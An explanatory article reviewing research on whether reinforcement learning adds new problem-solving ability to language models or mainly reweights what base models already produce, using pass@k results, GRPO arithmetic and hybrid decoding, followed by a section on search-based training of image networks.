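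Suppose one approach works on 90% of problems and another on the remaining 10%, and the model can't tell which kind of problem it has. A base model that chooses evenly between them will try both within a few attempts. Training rewards the first approach more often, so the model may come to choose it 99.9% of the time. Its average score rises, but its chance of solving a problem of the rarer kind within 256 attempts falls from nearly 100% to 23%.

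The problems solved before and after training overlap heavily. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, an American high-school math competition, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In one batch of about 50 programming problems, both the starting model and the trained model solved 19, the starting model alone solved four, and the trained model alone solved one.

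*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school word problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterward. When the base model made 64 attempts at each, it solved all 29. But these problems were not hard for it, since nearly a quarter of its single attempts were correct.

Training on outside solutions gave a different result. Yue and colleagues tested a distilled model, one trained on the written reasoning of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. It scored well above its base model at every k they tried. A small model can evidently learn to solve more problems when it trains on a stronger model's solutions.

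### Longer training

Yue and colleagues left open whether a much longer training run would change the outcome. In 2025, Nvidia researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for thousands of steps. ProRL, the resulting paper, argues that prolonged reinforcement learning does expand what a model can solve, particularly in subjects where the starting model is weak.

Nvidia's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes the training recipe, which used 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, usually with 16 attempts per problem, and took about 16,000 GPU-hours. A penalty kept the model close to a reference copy of itself, and whenever progress stalled, the team replaced the reference with the current model. Average accuracy on a single attempt improved by 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

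In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) then gave the ProRL model and its starting model thousands of attempts per problem, up to 8,192 in mathematics and 16,384 on some puzzles. Four of the paper's eight authors had also worked on ProRL. The table gives their counts for its second version.

| Problems solved by | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 1,349 | 1,039 |
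| The trained model only | 9 | 39 |
| The starting model only | 62 | 113 |
| Neither | 127 | 666 |

After training, the model solved 48 problems that the original model had not, but failed on 175 that the original had solved. Some of these differences are due to chance. If both models solve a problem once in 8,192 attempts on average, and each gets 8,192 attempts, there is a 23% chance that only the first succeeds and the same chance that only the second does. But chance would produce equal gains and losses on average, so it can't explain a ratio of more than three to one.

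Results varied widely between puzzles. On a hard graph-coloring task, the trained model scored 96% with one attempt and the starting model scored 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On three other puzzles, an earlier ProRL version kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts tested. On a leg-counting task, that version scored 28% with one attempt, compared with 4% for the starting model, but fell behind with 1,024 attempts, scoring 30% to the starting model's 40%.

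ProRL therefore seems to be right that training can add solutions outside mathematics, but training also removed more solutions than it added. The losses were much smaller in larger models. One with 14 billion parameters gained the ability to solve 16 problems and lost the ability to solve 23.

Wu and colleagues also trained one base model in two ways on the same problems. Supervised training, which imitates worked solutions, kept or raised coverage on all six benchmarks. Reinforcement learning lowered coverage on four. On Minerva, reinforcement learning did better with one attempt (41% against 36%) but worse with 256 (55% against 67%).

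### Lucky answers

Most mathematics benchmarks check only the final answer. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would get 23% of the problems right at k = 256 attempts, 64% at k = 1,024 and almost all of them at k = 8,192. Language models don't guess evenly, but when k is large, a model that varies its guesses on problems it can't solve is more likely to hit the right answer by chance.

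Base models tend to give more varied final answers than trained models. Wu and colleagues measured this variety across 32 attempts. ProRL's starting model had roughly the variety of 3.7 equally common answers per problem, and training cut this to 1.9. More varied answers are more likely to include the correct one by chance, so part of the base models' lead when many attempts are allowed could be luck.

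Yue and colleagues checked whether correct answers were lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind them on the hardest problems each model solved. On the school word problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model had one for five of six, excluding one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. Lucky guesses were about equally common in the two models, though the AIME sample is tiny. The curves also cross in programming, where a lucky guess rarely passes a whole test suite.

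An unreliable evaluator causes a similar problem. Wu and colleagues used a language model to judge answers to one set of factual questions, with at least 1,024 attempts at each question. If a judge accepts one in every thousand wrong answers, a model that never answers correctly will appear to solve 64% of the questions after 1,024 attempts at each.

### Why a group of failures teaches nothing

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen solutions that turn up while the model trains, so it depends on search. GRPO makes the dependence easy to see. For each problem, the model makes a group of attempts, and each attempt gets an advantage

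A = (r − m) / s,

where r is its reward (1 or 0), m is the average reward in the group and s is the standard deviation. The update makes attempts with a positive advantage likelier and the others less likely. If one attempt in 16 succeeds, it gets an advantage of 3.87 and each failure gets −0.26.

If all 16 fail, r and m are both zero, so every advantage is zero. (A small constant added to s prevents division by zero.) The rewards then contribute nothing to the weight update. The advantages are also zero when every attempt succeeds. Some methods discard such groups and sample more problems to replace them, which Yue and colleagues found took three to six times as many attempts per update.

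The table shows how many of 10,000 groups of 16 contain at least one success, if the chance per attempt stays the same.

| Chance of success per attempt | Groups with a success |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8,147 |
| 0.01 | 1,485 |
| 0.001 | 159 |
| 0.0001 | 16 |
| 0.000001 | 0.16 |

If the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, 160,000 attempts should produce about 159 groups it can learn from, and each update then makes later successes more frequent. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, the expected number of such groups is 0.16, so 160,000 attempts will probably produce no successes.

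AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and improved far beyond them. It never had this problem because every game of Go has a winner, so it could learn from every game which moves to favor. Yue and colleagues point to another difference, the number of possible texts a language model can choose from. There are so many that the model can only explore near what its base model would write, since almost anything else is nonsense and earns no reward.

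### More attempts per problem

The direct remedy is more computation. Getting 159 useful groups at a success rate of one in a million takes 1,000 times as many attempts, or about 160 million. Dividing the same number of attempts into larger groups doesn't help with this, because a rare solution turns up just as often in 312 groups of 512 as in 10,000 groups of 16.

Training with larger groups of attempts per problem may help preserve solutions the model already has. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) continued training the ProRL model after it had stopped improving at 3,000 steps. Its mathematics scores fell with 16 attempts per problem but rose again with 512.

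Liu and colleagues reason that because probabilities add up to 1, making one correct solution more likely must make others less likely, including correct ones that did not appear in the group. A solution with a probability of 0.01 is missing from 85% of groups of 16 but only 0.6% of groups of 512. They prove that, for a single update, the possible loss from missing solutions shrinks as the group grows.

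The proof treats a solution as a single choice between tokens. Real solutions run to thousands of tokens, and even a group of 512 samples will not contain almost any given exact text, so the theorem is at best a rough guide. Yue and colleagues had earlier raised the group size from 8 to 32. Coverage at high k improved but remained below the base model's.

Partial credit also lets a model learn from failed attempts. In *Scaling Up RL*, a program that passed three of ten tests earned a reward of 0.3, so the model could learn from a group in which no program was fully correct. The logic puzzles also had graded rewards, which may be one reason the model improved so much on them.

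### Hints and a little teaching

Suppose a solution needs two ideas, and the model has a 0.001 probability of finding each. It then solves the problem once in a million attempts. If a hint supplies the first idea, the probability of success rises to 0.001, and about 159 of 10,000 groups contain a success. Training on the hinted version might raise the probability of finding the second idea to one half. The model would then solve the original problem without the hint once in 2,000 attempts, and about 80 of 10,000 groups would contain a success. Training on easier related problems can have the same effect, as it did for AlphaProof.

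Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested a method of this kind on five models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each round has three steps:

1. The model makes up to 256 attempts at every training problem, and the researchers record when it first succeeds.
2. They pick ten problems that it solved only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it failed to solve in 256, choosing those closest to the two limits. A teacher supplies worked solutions to these 20, and the model learns to imitate them.
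3. The model trains with ordinary GRPO on problems chosen to suit its current level. If it fails most of them, the selection includes easier ones, so that enough groups contain a success.

After three rounds, average coverage at 256 attempts was 9.8 points higher than for the starting models. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered this coverage by 0.5 points. Accuracy at one attempt also rose for all five models.

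The paper's title gives reinforcement learning more credit than this design can support, because the teacher's solutions brought in outside ideas. Strikingly few solutions were needed, covering at most 60 problems over the three rounds. The evidence is still limited, because two of the three test sets were AIME papers of 30 problems each, where a single problem changes the score by 3.3 points and a model could reach a correct answer by luck in 256 attempts.

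### Borrowing one token in 25

Coverage measures what a trained model produces by itself, so it may understate the value of what the model learned. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a hybrid of a 4-billion-parameter base model and its trained version. At each step, the hybrid compares the two models' most probable next tokens. If they match, it samples a token from the base model as usual. If they differ, it uses the trained model's token.

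The models differed at about 4% of positions. On 120 AIME problems, training had raised single-attempt accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%, and the hybrid reached 18.4%, which is 90.5% of the gain. The hybrid's answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so about 250 tokens per answer came from the trained model. Each of these tokens also changed the text that the base model continued from, and the hybrid's answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's.

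The trained model always began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same recovered 35% of the gain. The tokens borrowed later in the answer added more than that, and most of them were ordinary changes of wording. The trained model also wrote "Wait" about six times per answer, but accuracy fell to 4.5% when a fixed rule made the base model write it at certain points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training may teach a model to detect when its reasoning has gone wrong.

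| Attempts | Base model | Trained model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The trained model's lead over the base model was still more than eight points at 64 attempts but had disappeared by 256, so a test that stops early can miss the base model catching up. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters kept a clear lead and inferred that the models had learned new ways of reasoning, but it tested only 16 attempts per question.

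At 256 attempts, the hybrid solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%. Choosing the base model or the trained model at random for each whole answer gave 61.5%, so the improvement came from combining them within an answer. The trained model's decisions apparently remain useful without the loss of variety that came with them. The hybrid's lead over the base model is less certain, since the 95% interval runs from slightly below zero to 10.7 points. Because the hybrid's answers varied more than the trained model's, it may also have reached more correct answers by luck.

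### Equal attempts and equal computation

The three methods use different amounts of computation per attempt. The trained model's answers are twice as long as the base model's, and the hybrid runs both models for every token. The next table compares the methods at a similar amount of computation per problem, based on the average answer lengths in Zhang and colleagues' main run.

| | Tokens per attempt | Attempts | Tokens processed | Problems solved |
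|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3,248 | 256 | 831,000 | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 6,504 | 128 | 833,000 | 57.1% |
| Hybrid | 6,217, in both models | 64 | 796,000 | 54.7% |

The order is now reversed, though the calculation is rough because the compute needed for each token depends on the length of the text before it. Zhang and colleagues describe the hybrid as a way to study training, and it would be a poor use of a large compute budget. With a small budget, the trained model is the better choice. It solves 19.8% of the problems in a single attempt. The base model solves 20.8% in four attempts, which take about as much compute as two by the trained model.

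Without a reliable evaluator, the base model's rare successes are worth little, and the trained model's higher accuracy per attempt matters far more.

Pass@k can't show whether a solution is absolutely new, because the base model could in principle produce any text given unlimited attempts. Wu and colleagues therefore count a problem as accessible only if the chance of solving it exceeds some threshold. If training raises that chance from one in a million to one in a thousand, a test with 256 attempts will probably miss the change. With 10,000 attempts, the problem would appear newly solvable, but with ten million it would appear to have been solvable before training. Training has made the problem solvable for a user who can make 10,000 attempts.

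For models of up to 32 billion parameters trained on problems with checkable answers, the evidence favors Yue and colleagues' view that ordinary reinforcement learning mostly shifts probability toward solutions the base model could already produce, and often loses some rare ones. The exceptions came from puzzles on which the starting model was weak and from training with outside help. Nobody has published the same test for the largest systems. GPT-6 Astra has solved open mathematical problems, but outsiders can't sample its base model to see whether it would ever have found those proofs.

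### Searching for a network's weights

Setting a network's weights is also a search problem. The simplest method would be to draw weights at random until a set fits the training data. The standard method, gradient descent, starts from one random set and repeatedly adjusts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.

Random guessing quickly becomes impractical as the number of images grows. If a random network's yes-or-no answers were like coin flips, it would label 16 images correctly once in about 65,000 tries and 100 images once in about 10^30. A real network's answers are not independent, so the true rates would differ. Gradient descent avoids this problem by using a graded error. A network that gives the right label a probability of 2% instead of 1% is still wrong, but its error is smaller, and that difference gives gradient descent a direction in which to adjust the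 network. If sixteen attempts all fail and receive a reward of zero, they provide no such direction.

The two methods could also tend to find different solutions. Many sets of weights fit the same training images but classify new ones differently. Random guessing finds each kind of solution in proportion to the share of all possible weights that produce it, while gradient descent finds it in proportion to the share of starting points that lead to it. If a simple rule takes up 1% of the possible weights and a convoluted one 0.001%, guessing will find the simple rule a thousand times as often, but gradient descent might find either one more often. Comparing the methods directly requires guessing many networks that fit the data, which is feasible only for very small networks and data sets.

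Vegesna and Dahal (2025), in *Decoupling Search and Learning in Neural Net Training*, made search practical by moving it out of the weights. They searched for activations, the numbers that a network's layers produce when it processes an image. Their method has four steps:

1. For each training image, they feed noisy versions into an untrained network to get 240 sets of activations.
2. They keep the 20 sets that give the correct label the highest probability, and mix and alter them to make 220 new ones.
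3. They repeat this for up to 300 generations in each of three blocks of layers, then briefly for the final output.
4. They train a network by gradient descent to reproduce the best activations found for each image.

The table shows accuracy on new images from two standard collections of small photographs, one with 10 categories and one with 100. In the last two rows, the training data also included shifted and mirrored copies of the images, and the search figures come from the better of two variants.

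| Images | Gradient descent alone | Search, then gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 categories | 89.1% | 88.3% |
| 100 categories | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| 10 categories, with copies | 93.0% | 92.0% |
| 100 categories, with copies | 71.8% | 69.2% |

More search improved accuracy up to a point, but it took a lot of computation. Under the published settings, the search tested about 112,000 new sets of activations for every image, while training passed each image through the network only 90 times. The final step also used gradient descent, so the experiment changed the network's training targets but kept the usual method of reaching them.

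The resulting networks differed from ordinary ones. Vegesna and Dahal compared activations by a distance that is 0 for the same direction and 1 for unrelated directions. The activations of ordinary networks stayed at a distance close to 1 from those the search had found. This doesn't show that gradient descent avoids such solutions. Two ordinary networks with different starting weights may also be far apart, because the same features can end up in different units. The paper doesn't report a comparison between two such networks. The search was also biased, because it smoothed the activations to make them learnable.

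Independent searches for the same image also found different activations, and more runs gave more variety. Vegesna and Dahal hope that choosing among many different solutions will eventually produce networks that do better on new images. So far, networks trained on activations found by search do slightly worse.
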